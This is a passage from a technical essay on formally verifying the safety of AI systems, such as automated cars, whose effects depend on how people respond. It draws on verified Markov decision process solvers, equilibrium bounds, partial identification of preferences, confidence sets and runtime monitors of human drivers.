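*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) used this shortcut with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against a few basic rules of logic. A Markov decision process is the model of a single decision-maker that underlies the Bellman equation. The paper's verified solver calculates with exact fractions, which grow longer and slower to handle in every round. Using the verified solver for every round of value iteration solved 24 of 47 test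 problems. Using a fast, unverified program for the earlier rounds and the verified solver for only the last one solved up to 40. Some of the solvable problems had millions of transitions.

Machine checking also catches errors made by experts. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to repair a textbook's proof for one version of value iteration.

Their solver picks the best action in each state and has no taste shocks. Logit models add exponentials, which exact fractions can't represent. Interval arithmetic handles these by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For example, e lies between 2.718281 and 2.718282, so the share of drivers who pull out in front of a car that always gives way, e/(1 + e), lies between 0.731058 and 0.731059. If the shocks are normally distributed and there are several options, each choice probability is an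 integral that needs its own error limit.

### When nothing is discounted

Safety specifications often do not discount the future, even though drivers may. For example, a limit on the probability that a car ever causes a collision gives a collision in ten years the same weight as one today. Without discounting, the error need not shrink by a fixed factor in each round.

Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that calculate such probabilities, have often stopped value iteration once a round changes the answer very little. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, warn that the result can then be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose that on each trip a car has one chance in ten million of colliding and the same chance of being retired safely. The probability that it eventually collides is one half. Value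 iteration starts at zero and reaches one in ten million after the first round. A program that stops when a round changes the answer by less than one in a million would stop there and report a collision probability of one in ten million.

Interval iteration avoids this mistake by calculating both a lower bound, which starts at 0, and an upper bound, which starts at 1. The true probability always lies between them. In the example, the bounds would still be 43% and 57% after ten million rounds, which is imprecise but correct. The program first has to simplify any loops in which a person could stay forever, because otherwise the upper bound may never come down.

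Kohlen and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the limits their program computes are correct, even with rounding. They tested the program on 49 problems with one million to 100 million states. It brought the limits within one in a million of each other in under ten minutes on every problem, and was about as fast as unverified programs. The steps that read and simplify the model remain unverified.

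A verifier can solve the Bellman equation for people's choice probabilities and then use these to calculate the probability of harm, carrying the error bounds from the first calculation into the second.

### How the number of states grows

The model of Zurcher's bus had 90 states. A model of one driver at the junction might include the approaching car's distance and speed, the time the driver has waited, and the driver's belief that the car will give way. With 20 levels for each of these four variables, it would have 160,000 states, which is easily few enough to solve. Two such drivers would have 25.6 billion joint states, far more than in the largest of those tests, and each further driver would multiply the number by 160,000.

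Models can avoid listing every state if each variable depends on only a few others. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler, 2024) presents a solver for such models, verified in Isabelle. An outside program does the hardest optimisation, and a verified checker confirms its answers. The solutions are approximate, so whether they help a proof depends on how small the remaining error is.

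Hidden information causes a more fundamental difficulty. A driver who can't see which software an approaching car is running has to infer it from what the car has done so far. In the earlier example, drivers could summarise the past by counting how often cars gave way, but in general the best choice can depend on the whole history.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such partially observed problems is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Known methods can take exponentially long. The problem is undecidable in general when the number of steps is unlimited. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine, in that case, whether some plan succeeds with more than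 a given probability.

Discounting makes an approximate answer possible. If β is 0.95, payoffs are between −1 and 1, and there are no taste shocks, ignoring everything after 194 steps changes the values by less than 0.001. But if a person can observe one of two things at each step, there are more than 10⁵⁸ possible histories to plan for over those 194 steps.

These results describe worst cases, and many particular models are much easier to solve. They also cast doubt on the model, since a driver with two seconds to decide is not solving a PSPACE-hard problem. An analyst can instead assume that people follow a simpler rule, such as counting, and the verifier then only has to compute the rule's consequences. But the analyst has to show that people would keep using that rule under a new AI policy, whereas the best plan adapts to the new policy by definition.

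### Several equilibria

When people respond to one another, or an AI system responds to them, the verifier has to solve for a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, but finding it is PPAD-complete, as Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 for games with several players and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed soon afterwards for two. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though the path to it may be too long to follow. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves every instance of one quickly.

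Finding one equilibrium is not enough for a proof, as with the developer who reviewed traffic every month. Suppose the developer now keeps retraining the cars on recent traffic, so that they give way with a probability of 0.35 plus the share of drivers who recently pulled out, to a maximum of 1. With g at 1 and c at 6, there are three equilibria, in which 8.3%, 45% and 73.1% of drivers pull out. A solver that starts from the old share of 11.9% settles at 8.3%, and more rounds can compute that figure to any desired precision. That equilibrium meets the specification's 20% limit, but the other two exceed it. If half of drivers pull out for a while, perhaps during a holiday rush, the same retraining raises the share to 73.1%.

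Interval arithmetic can find all the equilibria by ruling out ranges that contain none. If between 20% and 21% of drivers pull out, the cars will give way 55% to 56% of the time, and between 15.4% and 16.3% of drivers will then pull out. The two ranges for drivers don't overlap, so no equilibrium lies between 20% and 21%. Checking all 100 ranges of one percentage point leaves only 7–10%, 42–47% and 73–74%. This works well for one share, but for ten groups of drivers who affect one another, the same grid has 10²⁰ cells.

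A developer can also design the AI policy so that there is only one equilibrium. This is guaranteed if a rise of one percentage point in the share of drivers who pull out always leads, through retraining, to a rise of less than one point in the next round. In the example, the next round's rise can reach 1.5 points. If the cars instead give way with a probability of 0.35 plus half the recent share, that rise never exceeds 0.75 points. The only equilibrium is then 6.2%, and retraining leads there from any starting point.

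Real AI systems seldom learn by such a simple formula. Training may change billions of parameters, and each new version changes the behaviour that the next one trains on. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an AI system should keep updating its world model and verifying its policy as it learns. In a warehouse where the traffic changes, for example, a verifier could reject updates that might lead to collisions. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that methods with full guarantees still need explicit, finite models and a search through their states that takes a lot of computation. Checking each update against current behaviour would also miss the rise to 73.1%, unless the verifier's model included how drivers respond to the update.

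### Tools that check equilibria

PRISM-games is a model checker for games that involve both chance and several decision-makers. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how it works. In each round of value iteration, it solves a small one-shot game at every state, with payoffs based on the values of the possible next states. If the players' interests are directly opposed, a standard optimisation method solves each game efficiently. Other games take longer, and *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) identifies this solving time as the main limitation as the number of players grows. One case study compares two, three and four users who share a communication channel.

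When a game has several equilibria, PRISM-games looks for the one with the highest total payoff or the one with the most equal payoffs. People may not reach either one. In the retraining example, drivers are best off when 73.1% pull out, but if the share starts near its old value, it moves to 8.3%.

A study of two aircraft on a collision course shows why modelling people's goals can still be worthwhile. Neural networks advise each pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot's trust in the advice tends to rise after following it and fall after ignoring it. An analysis that treats the other pilot as an opponent misses safe manoeuvres that are available when both pilots want to avoid a collision. In equilibrium, the aircraft reach a safe separation sooner. The calculation covered only a short time ahead and used prototype software.

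Rational verification comes closer to what a safety proof needs, because it can check whether a property holds in every equilibrium. EVE, a tool that Julian Gutierrez and colleagues released in 2018, does this for games in which each player has a yes-or-no goal, such as eventually getting across the junction. It does not handle graded payoffs or taste shocks. Its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

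### Neural networks as solvers

Economists now use neural networks to solve models with too many states to list. In *Deep Equilibrium Nets* (2022), for example, Marlon Azinovic, Luca Gaegauf and Simon Scheidegger train a network to give people's decisions in any state of the economy. They simulate the economy and adjust the network to reduce violations of the equilibrium conditions in the states the simulation visits. Small remaining violations are evidence that the solution is accurate, but they do not bound its error in states the simulation seldom visits.

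For a single decision-maker, a verifier could guarantee how accurate a network's answer is by applying one more round of value iteration and bounding how much the answer changes. The bound would have to hold at every possible state, including those outside the sample.

This check does not work for equilibria in general, because an answer can almost satisfy the conditions and still be far from any equilibrium. Suppose the cars give way with a probability of 0.4 plus 0.8 times the recent share, up to 1. If 72% of drivers pull out, the model predicts 70.2% for the next round, a mismatch of only 1.8 percentage points. Because the mismatch is slightly larger on either side of 72%, training could stop there, even though the only equilibrium is 11.4%.

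### What cheaper proofs would change

Until recently, people had to write most formal proofs by hand, and the solvers of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz took about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs. AI has made this work much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the language model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small program checks such a proof and rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the AI system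 that wrote it.

The lack of verified tools is therefore probably temporary. AI could write and verify a solver for logit models, an interval search for equilibria and the unverified parts of existing model checkers. It could also look for theorems that make a long calculation unnecessary. At the junction, for instance, the value of pulling out cannot exceed g, so with g at 1 the share of drivers who pull out never exceeds 73.1%, whatever the AI policy, people's beliefs or the equilibrium. If the specification allowed up to 75%, this short argument would be enough.

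The complexity results still apply even if proofs become easier to write. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, certain instances of PSPACE-hard problems have no short proof. For undecidable problems, any proof system leaves some true answers unprovable. A proof also cannot determine which of several equilibria people will reach if the model allows them all.

The proofs also depend on a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs cover only particular ways of running the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system. Engineers can check the processor model against the processor's published specification, but no such specification exists for human drivers.

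Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same shift in a project to formalise a technical paper. The main human bottleneck was preparing the definitions and theorem statements, which people had to compare with the paper by hand. For a model of drivers, people would have to check the payoffs, beliefs and taste shocks against evidence about real drivers.

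## How can a verifier use a structural model that is only partly known?

Evidence about real drivers seldom narrows the payoffs to a single set, because behaviour under the old AI policy usually does not identify behaviour under a new one. The verifier can then prove the specification for the analyst's best estimate, prove it for every set of payoffs that fits the evidence, or rely on the model only while a monitor finds that people's behaviour fits it and assume the worst otherwise.

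The choice makes a large difference at the junction. Suppose an automated car always gives way, and each time it brakes for a driver who pulls out, it has a 0.001 chance of a crash, usually because the car behind hits it. The specification now limits the chance of a crash per encounter, which is 0.001 times the share of drivers who pull out. The analyst has data on the old traffic, in which 11.9% of drivers pulled out, and has good reason to believe that the gain g from getting away sooner is between −1 and 1.

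| What the proof assumes about waiting drivers | Largest share pulling out | Largest crash probability per encounter | Limit of 0.0005 | Limit of 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the fitted decision rule | 11.9% | 0.00012 | Passes | Passes |
| They match the best estimate, here g = −0.4 | 40.1% | 0.00040 | Passes | Passes |
| They have some g from −1 to 1 | 73.1% | 0.00073 | Fails | Passes |
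| They may do anything (full nondeterminism) | 100% | 0.001 | Fails | Fails |

If g is positive, the true crash probability is above 0.0005, so a verifier that uses either the fitted rule or the best estimate may approve a car that breaks that limit. A verifier that covers every g from −1 to 1 avoids this mistake and can still prove the limit of 0.0008, which it could not do under full nondeterminism.

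### Proving the specification for one model

Engineers have based proofs on a single driver model for some time. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) takes a computer model of how a driver watches the road, makes decisions and controls the car, and converts it into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability for each step from one state to another. One lookup table gives the result of each control step, and another gives the probability of each decision. The chain reproduces every possible outcome of the driver model, as long as the model's assumed distributions are right. A model checker can then calculate the exact probability of a collision in the chain.

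A structural model improves on fixed tables because it recomputes the probabilities of human choices for each new AI policy. But if the analyst enters a single estimate of the payoffs, the proof covers only drivers with exactly those payoffs.

Sometimes a single estimate is enough. For example, all the payoffs that fit the couriers' past choices predict the same response to a fixed bonus for night shifts, so only sampling error remains. The verifier can also use a single estimate to reject a bad policy with little computation. If the specification fails for the best estimate, the verifier doesn't need to try other payoffs.

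### Proving it for every model that fits

To cover the whole identified set, the verifier looks for the worst case within it. At the junction, that means finding the largest share of drivers who could pull out:

maximise 1 / (1 + exp(−g + c(1 − y)))

subject to g − c/2 = −2 and −1 ≤ g ≤ 1

The equation keeps only the payoffs that reproduce the old traffic. Here y is the probability that drivers assign to the car giving way. When y = 1, the maximum is 73.1%, at g = 1 and c = 6.

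This answer follows from the assumption that g is at most 1 and does not depend on the old traffic data. The 0.0008 limit would still hold for a g of up to 1.39, but at 1.5 the crash probability is 0.00082. The data do help with drivers who are less sure of the car. If they believe y is 0.9, at most 59.9% of them pull out. Without the data, the analyst could not rule out a c of zero, and the maximum would again be 73.1%. A proof that covers the whole learning period has to use 73.1% anyway.

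Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this kind of search to dynamic models. Their method looks for the highest and lowest values of some outcome, such as average welfare or the share of people who take an action. It searches over payoffs and new choice probabilities together, subject to three conditions:

- the payoffs reproduce the recorded choices;
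- the payoffs satisfy whatever the analyst is willing to assume, for example that costs are not negative;
- the new choice probabilities solve the model under the new policy.

For Rust's bus model, this search has 270 unknowns (180 payoffs and 90 new choice probabilities). If the outcome is a single number, its possible values form an interval, so the analyst needs to find only the two endpoints.

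Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. A subsidy cuts its entry cost by 20%. In the long run this makes the firm active 6.4 percentage points less of the time, because it leaves more readily when coming back is cheap. An analyst who doesn't know the firm's costs can only bound the change:

| Assumptions about the firm | Possible change in time spent active, in percentage points |
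|---|---|
| Entry and fixed costs are not negative, staying out earns nothing, and the analyst knows operating profits | −12.4 to 0 |
| Also, profits rise with demand, and entering costs at least the first period's profit but no more than expected lifetime profits | −12.4 to −3.4 |
| Also, the scrap value does not depend on demand | −12.4 to −4.2 |

The extra assumptions establish that the subsidy reduces activity, which a policy maker may want to know, but they don't change the lower end of the interval. If a specification forbade a fall of more than 10 points, the proof would fail under all three sets of assumptions, so the two added sets would not help. Since a safety specification usually concerns one end of the interval, it is useful to check which assumptions move that end before working to defend them.

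The calculation also needs more care in a proof than in economics. Kalouptsidi and colleagues do it with standard numerical optimisation software, which can stop at a local maximum below the true maximum. The reported maximum would then be too low, which is an error in the unsafe direction. A verifier therefore has to rule out higher values, for example with interval arithmetic.

Once the analyst has a range for each choice probability, a model checker can use the ranges directly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites a 2013 method for Markov decision processes with convex uncertainties, where the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a set such as an interval. The method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Giving the checker a separate range for each situation is simple but loses information, because a driver has the same g in every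 situation. Suppose half the cars on a road always give way, the other half never do, and drivers can tell them apart. The share of drivers who pull out is at most 73.1% for the courteous cars, when g is 1, and at most 4.7% for the assertive ones, when g is −1. Treating the ranges separately gives an average of at most 38.9%, but no single g produces both extremes, so the true maximum is 36.9%. The looser bound is still valid, but the gap can be much larger in a model with many situations.

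### When the taste shocks are in doubt

All these bounds assume that the taste shocks follow the logit model's extreme value distribution. Christensen and Connault let the distribution vary too, within a distance δ of the one the analyst assumed. They measure distance with a statistical divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Infinitely many distributions can lie within δ, but Christensen and Connault show that, for fixed payoffs, searching over them is equivalent to solving a problem with only a few unknowns.

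At the junction, with g at 1 and c free to adjust so that the model still fits the old traffic, their result gives a short formula:

share pulling out ≤ η log(1 − p + p exp(1/η)) + ηδ

Here p is the logit share, 0.731, and η is any positive number. Suppose δ = 0.01, which is roughly the distance between the logit distribution and a version in which everyone's taste for pulling out is a quarter of a unit stronger. The formula gives 79.2% with η = 3 and 82.4% with η = 1. Both are valid upper bounds, but the first is tighter. An untrusted program can therefore search for a good η, and the verifier only has to evaluate the formula once. If payoffs are also uncertain, the bound has to hold for every possible payoff.

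The crash probability is then at most 0.00079, so the limit of 0.0008 still holds. At δ = 0.05 the bound on the share rises to 86.2% and the proof fails. By δ = 0.31 the bound reaches 100%, so the structural model constrains the share no more than full nondeterminism does.

Christensen and Connault's example shows how much a prediction can depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and the analyst wants to predict how often a new tax will leave exactly one firm in it. If the unseen part of profits follows a normal distribution, the tax lowers the chance of a monopoly from 75% to 14.3%. Across all mean-zero distributions that fit the same data, the chance after the tax ranges from 0 to 37.9%. They also tried a common shortcut, extrapolating from the prediction's response to very small changes in the distribution. It worked for very small δ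 but gave the wrong bounds for larger δ, so it would be a poor basis for a certificate.

### When the model allows several outcomes

A model may not determine the outcome even when the analyst knows everyone's payoffs. In the retraining example, where the developer keeps updating the cars on recent traffic, the share of drivers who pull out could settle at 8.3%, 45% or 73.1% with the same drivers. Economists usually estimate the payoffs and then simulate the new policy, but simulating it requires choosing one of the three outcomes.

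*Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) removes the simulation step. An incomplete model predicts a set of possible outcomes without choosing among them. Li writes the conditions for the old and new policies as a single system, in which behaviour under the new policy is one more unknown. The analyst then finds the values of that unknown that satisfy all the conditions. Li shows that this is the same mathematical problem as finding which payoffs fit the data, so existing methods for payoffs also work for counterfactuals. At the retraining junction, the answer would include all three shares, and the verifier would use the highest.

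The way an analyst writes the conditions can affect how wide the bounds are. Some conditions hold for every person, such as the condition that nobody could do better by acting differently, while others hold only on average, such as the condition that the unseen shocks have a mean of zero. An analyst can always rewrite the first kind as an average, but Li shows that this can discard information and widen the bounds considerably. In some models the method returns a slightly larger set than the true identified set. Li proves that, if the analyst has stated the conditions properly, no reliable statistical test on a finite sample can tell the two sets apart. The larger set is harmless in a safety proof, because a bound that holds throughout it also holds throughout the smaller one.

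Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, keep the two-step workflow but carry the whole set of outcomes through it. They distinguish uncertainty about which equilibrium people will reach, about shocks the analyst cannot see, about payoffs the data do not identify, and about the sample. Their application to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve took less than an hour to compute on consumer hardware. A verifier can assume the worst case for the equilibria and the payoffs, and use probabilities for the shocks. Neither method removes the uncertainty about the sample, because an unlucky sample can produce the wrong set of payoffs.

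### Why a confidence set makes the guarantee statistical

An identified set describes what unlimited data would show. With a finite sample, the analyst has to use a confidence set, which is built by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated proportion of samples, often 95%. The verifier can prove the specification for every value in the confidence set, but applying the result to the real system assumes that the set contains the true value. At the 95% level, that assumption is false in up to 5% of samples, so the final guarantee holds with at most 95% confidence, even if every step of the proof is certain.

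For example, watching 1,000 drivers in the second town gave a 95% confidence interval of 67.8% to 77.8% for the share who pull out in front of a car that always gives way. At the upper end, the crash probability is 0.00078 per encounter, which is below the limit of 0.0008, so the car passes. Only an upper end that is too low is dangerous, so if the true crash probability were above the limit, this procedure would approve the car in up to about 2.5% of samples.

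That 2.5% is about 30 times the crash probability the specification allows. It is also a different kind of risk, because a false certificate affects every encounter with every car the developer sells, while a crash affects only one. At a one-sided confidence level of 99.9%, the upper end rises to 80.3% and the same data no longer prove the limit. To prove it at that level, the analyst would need to watch about 1,100 drivers, provided the observed share stayed the same.

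In small samples, sampling error can exceed the uncertainty about payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a study of Colombian textile exporters, which had found that subsidies to export revenue brought in more per peso than subsidies to the cost of starting to export (entry subsidies). Under their strongest assumptions, the estimated identified set for the entry subsidy ran from 8.9 to 9.4 pesos of extra revenue per peso spent. The 90% confidence interval, based on data from only 64 firms, ran from 5.0 to 13.6. The theory guarantees the interval's confidence level only in the limit of large samples, although the method had the right coverage in simulations.

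Kline and Tamer use Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior probability for each possible model. A Bayesian verifier could state the probability that this particular certificate is true, which a confidence level does not give. But that probability depends on the analyst's prior, which other people may not accept, especially when there is little data.

### Using the model only while people fit it

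Both proofs so far are complete before the car goes on the road. A monitor can then add information about the particular driver the car meets. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) developed an early monitor of this kind for automated cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*.

It builds on reachability analysis, which works backwards from collisions to find every situation in which the car can no longer be sure of avoiding one. At the edge of this unsafe set, a safety controller takes over from the car's ordinary planner. The standard calculation assumes the other driver might do anything the vehicle physically can. This makes the unsafe set so large that the car may fail to enter a roundabout even when the other driver is slowing down to let it in.

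Tian and colleagues use a structural model to shrink the unsafe set. In their model, the driver's reward depends on speed, comfort, keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded traffic by inverse reinforcement learning. The driver and the car play a leader–follower game, in which the leader chooses a plan by anticipating the follower's reaction, and the follower chooses the best response to that plan. The logit formula gives the probability of each plan the driver might choose.

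The car does not know whether the driver will lead or follow, or how well the model describes them. It considers both roles and three values of the rationality parameter (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates their probabilities as it watches the driver. It then takes four steps:

1. It predicts the driver's possible plans, given its own plan.
2. It discards plans with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the plans that remain.
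4. It looks up the unsafe set for a driver who may do anything within those limits.

If the driver behaves strangely, the lowest rationality parameter becomes the most probable. Nearly all plans are then about equally likely, so few fall below the threshold, and the limits widen until the car is again prepared for almost anything the driver might do.

In simulations of a roundabout, Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with the worst-case one:

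| Simulated driver | Safety overrides, worst-case monitor | Safety overrides, monitor with driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows the model with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Does not react to the car at all | 42.1 | 41.7 |

The paper defines an override count as the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller is active. It describes the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20%, which would be correct only if the figures were percentages of time steps and the 20% meant percentage points. In either case, the relative fall is 80%. The monitor with the driver model therefore intervened far less than the worst-case monitor when drivers fitted the model, and about as often when they did not.

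No collisions occurred in these tests, but with 20 runs for each type of driver, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Two further tests, each removing one part of the method, showed that both the structural model and the check on it were necessary. In the first, the car kept the game but could not lower its trust in the model, and it had a collision rate of 25 with drivers who did not react. This figure must be a percentage, which means five collisions if this test also had 20 runs. In the second, the car could lower its trust but assumed that drivers ignore it. There were no collisions, but the safety controller was active for 24.7 time steps even with cooperative drivers, because the model could not explain why they made room and so the car never trusted it.

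The guarantee can fail when the car stops relying on the model. By then, the car may be somewhere that is safe only if the driver stays within the model's narrow limits. If the driver does something the model excluded, the monitor restores the larger unsafe set, but the car may already be inside it, with no manoeuvre certain to avoid a crash. The monitor cannot detect the problem earlier if the driver's behaviour fits the model until the last second.

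The reward weights also came from traffic among human drivers, so the Lucas critique still applies to them. The monitor limits the harm from wrong weights only when the error shows in a driver's behaviour early enough.

At the junction, the fallback also has to change what the car does if the monitor finds that drivers don't fit the model. Under worst-case assumptions, a car that keeps the same AI policy fails the limit of 0.0008. The car could, for example, approach slowly enough that a pull-out causes a crash with a probability of at most 0.0008. The limit would then hold even if every driver pulled out.

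### Planning for a change of mind

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) deals with part of the gap by treating the robot's belief about the person as part of the situation. The robot can then avoid a move that would become dangerous if later evidence changed that belief. In the simulated task, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on the same table, and the person may switch to another object after seeing where the robot is heading. Instead of a reward function, the human model is a learned decision rule, a neural network that predicts the person's movements with the robot's plan as an input.

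In 1,000 trials, a robot that prepared for the worst case collided in 1.4% and took 2.6 seconds on average. The robot that used the predictions collided in 1.9% and took 1.9 seconds. The difference of five collisions could easily be chance. The worst-case robot's collisions are more informative, because an exact solution of its game would rule out collisions from any safe starting position. Neural networks had only approximated that solution.

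The method's guarantee assumes that the robot always gives at least a certain minimum probability to whatever the person does next. Pandya and colleagues call this assumption an inference hypothesis, and the robot cannot confirm in advance that its predictions will meet it.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates unsafe sets inside a learned world model, which lets a robot guard against failures that are hard to describe geometrically. The robot can avoid only failures that the world model predicts, so the model's training data must include some unsafe outcomes. The implementation has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the failure detector and the calculated unsafe set may combine in ways that nobody has yet bounded.

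*Safety with Agency* (2025) avoids the prediction problem in assisted motor racing. Its system changes the human driver's commands as little as safety allows and needs no explicit model of the driver's intentions. This works when the driver's steering and braking pass through the system, but a car approaching the junction has no such control over the driver on the side road.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) presents the first verification framework for neural networks that approximate safety filters that account for the robot's own beliefs. It focuses verification on situations where the robot's inferences about the person should be reliable. The resulting filter restricts the robot much less than one verified without regard to reliability, but someone has to justify the judgement about where the inferences are reliable.

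### What each certificate takes on trust

The certificates differ mainly in what someone has to establish by other means:

| The proof covers | What it takes on trust about people |
|---|---|
| The best estimate | The payoffs, beliefs and taste shocks are exactly as estimated, and the payoffs and shocks stay the same under the new AI policy |
| Every model in the identified set | The assumed limits, such as g ≤ 1, are true and remain true under the new policy, and the shocks are within the allowed distance of the assumed distribution |
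| Every model in a 95% confidence set | The same, and also that the sample is not one of the unlucky 5%, is large enough for the method and represents the drivers the car will meet |
| Drivers who fit the model, with a monitor and a fallback | People do nothing the model excludes before the monitor reacts, and the fallback is still safe when the car switches to it |
| Any behaviour at all | Nothing about how often drivers pull out |

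Every row also uses a 0.001 chance that a pull-out causes a crash, which may itself depend on how drivers behave. Drivers who have learned that the car always stops may pull out later and leave it less room. If the chance of a crash doubled to 0.002, the bound for g between −1 and 1 would rise from 0.00073 to 0.00146, and the proof of the 0.0008 limit would no longer apply. Even full nondeterminism about whether drivers pull out does not cover how they pull out unless the verifier includes that too.

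### From correctness to consistency

The best-funded attempt to build tools for such proofs has changed its aims. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme first aimed to show that powerful AI systems could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that they should be deployed only with such guarantees. Its leaders then cancelled a planned machine learning project because they expected AI developers to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

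*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, starting with cybersecurity. It also describes the fallback approach, in which one certificate covers a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. The modelling language is meant to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where several possibilities exist but nobody can assign probabilities to them. A proof over an identified set needs both, because taste shocks have probabilities but the different values of g do not.

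Ammann sets a more modest goal for macroeconomics, epidemiology and similar fields. The evidence in these fields comes from many kinds of sources and the causes are uncertain, so the verifier may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. The thesis does not define consistency in detail, but the term presumably means that a model's assumptions should not contradict one another or the data.

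Such a check can find mistakes. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulated market, the common assumption that a firm's scrap value is zero conflicted with the data and two mild sets of assumptions about costs and profits. At the junction, the check would reject g = 1 with c = 4, because those payoffs imply that 26.9% of drivers pulled out in the old traffic, when only 11.9% did. But it would accept both g = −1 with c = 2 and g = 1 with c = 6. The first pair puts the crash probability of a car that always gives way at 0.00027 and the second at 0.00073, so a developer whose limit is 0.0005 would still not know whether the car is safe enough.

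## What can be guaranteed without a structural model?

A developer who cannot narrow down g and c may look for a guarantee that doesn't refer to them. The verifier could allow for any action people are able to take. Alternatively, the developer could keep policy changes too small for people to notice, predict responses from measured reactions to past surprises, or deploy in stages and re-estimate after each stage. Each approach replaces knowledge of people's preferences with some other assumption.

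### Allowing anything people can do

Under full nondeterminism, the verifier lists the actions open to each person, and the proof covers all of them, whatever preference, belief or mistake leads someone to choose one. The Lucas critique does not apply, because a new AI policy cannot invalidate the proof by changing which of these actions people choose.

Such a proof can be useful. Suppose an automated car approaches the junction at 50 km/h. It needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it can stop within 20.7 metres. A waiting driver is 5 metres from the car's path and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², so the driver needs at least 1.83 seconds to reach it. If the driver pulls out while the car is more than 20.7 metres away, the car stops in time. If the car is closer, it carries on, and its full length of 4.5 metres clears the driver's path within 1.82 seconds. The two therefore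 cannot collide, no matter when the driver pulls out, and the proof does not use g or c.

But the list of actions has to be right. A powerful electric car might accelerate at 5 m/s² and reach the automated car's path in 1.41 seconds. If it pulls out when the automated car is between about 15 and 21 metres away, the automated car can neither stop in time nor get past. Approaching more slowly doesn't help. A slower car stops sooner but takes longer to get past, and with these figures no steady speed works. Adding one fast car to the list makes it impossible to prove a useful system safe. If the list also includes drivers who would ram a parked car, no AI policy can rule out collisions. The developer then has to weaken the specification, for example to cover only collisions in which the automated car drives into something.

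The source of the list also matters. An analyst who assumes that drivers start from a standstill because every recorded driver did is again relying on a decision rule fitted to data. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way may no longer stop at the line, and one who rolls up to it at 10 km/h reaches the car's path in 1.12 seconds. Physical limits are safer than observed ones, but an AI system can change even what people are able to do. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gives its users a new action.

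### Changes too small to notice

Central banks use fitted models despite the Lucas critique. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when this is reasonable. In their model, the central bank occasionally switches between a low and a high money-growth regime. The public cannot see which regime is in force and infers it from past money growth. The direct effect of a policy change is its effect while people's beliefs about the regime stay fixed. If people revise those beliefs, the change also has an expectations-formation effect. A model fitted to one regime captures only the direct effect.

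The two effects can work against each other. Suppose cars at the junction start to give way 55% of the time, up from 50%. Until drivers notice, 11.9% still pull out, and the share of encounters that end in a near miss falls from 6.0% to 5.4%. Once drivers know, 15.4% pull out and the near-miss rate rises to 7.0%, so giving way more often has made the junction more dangerous.

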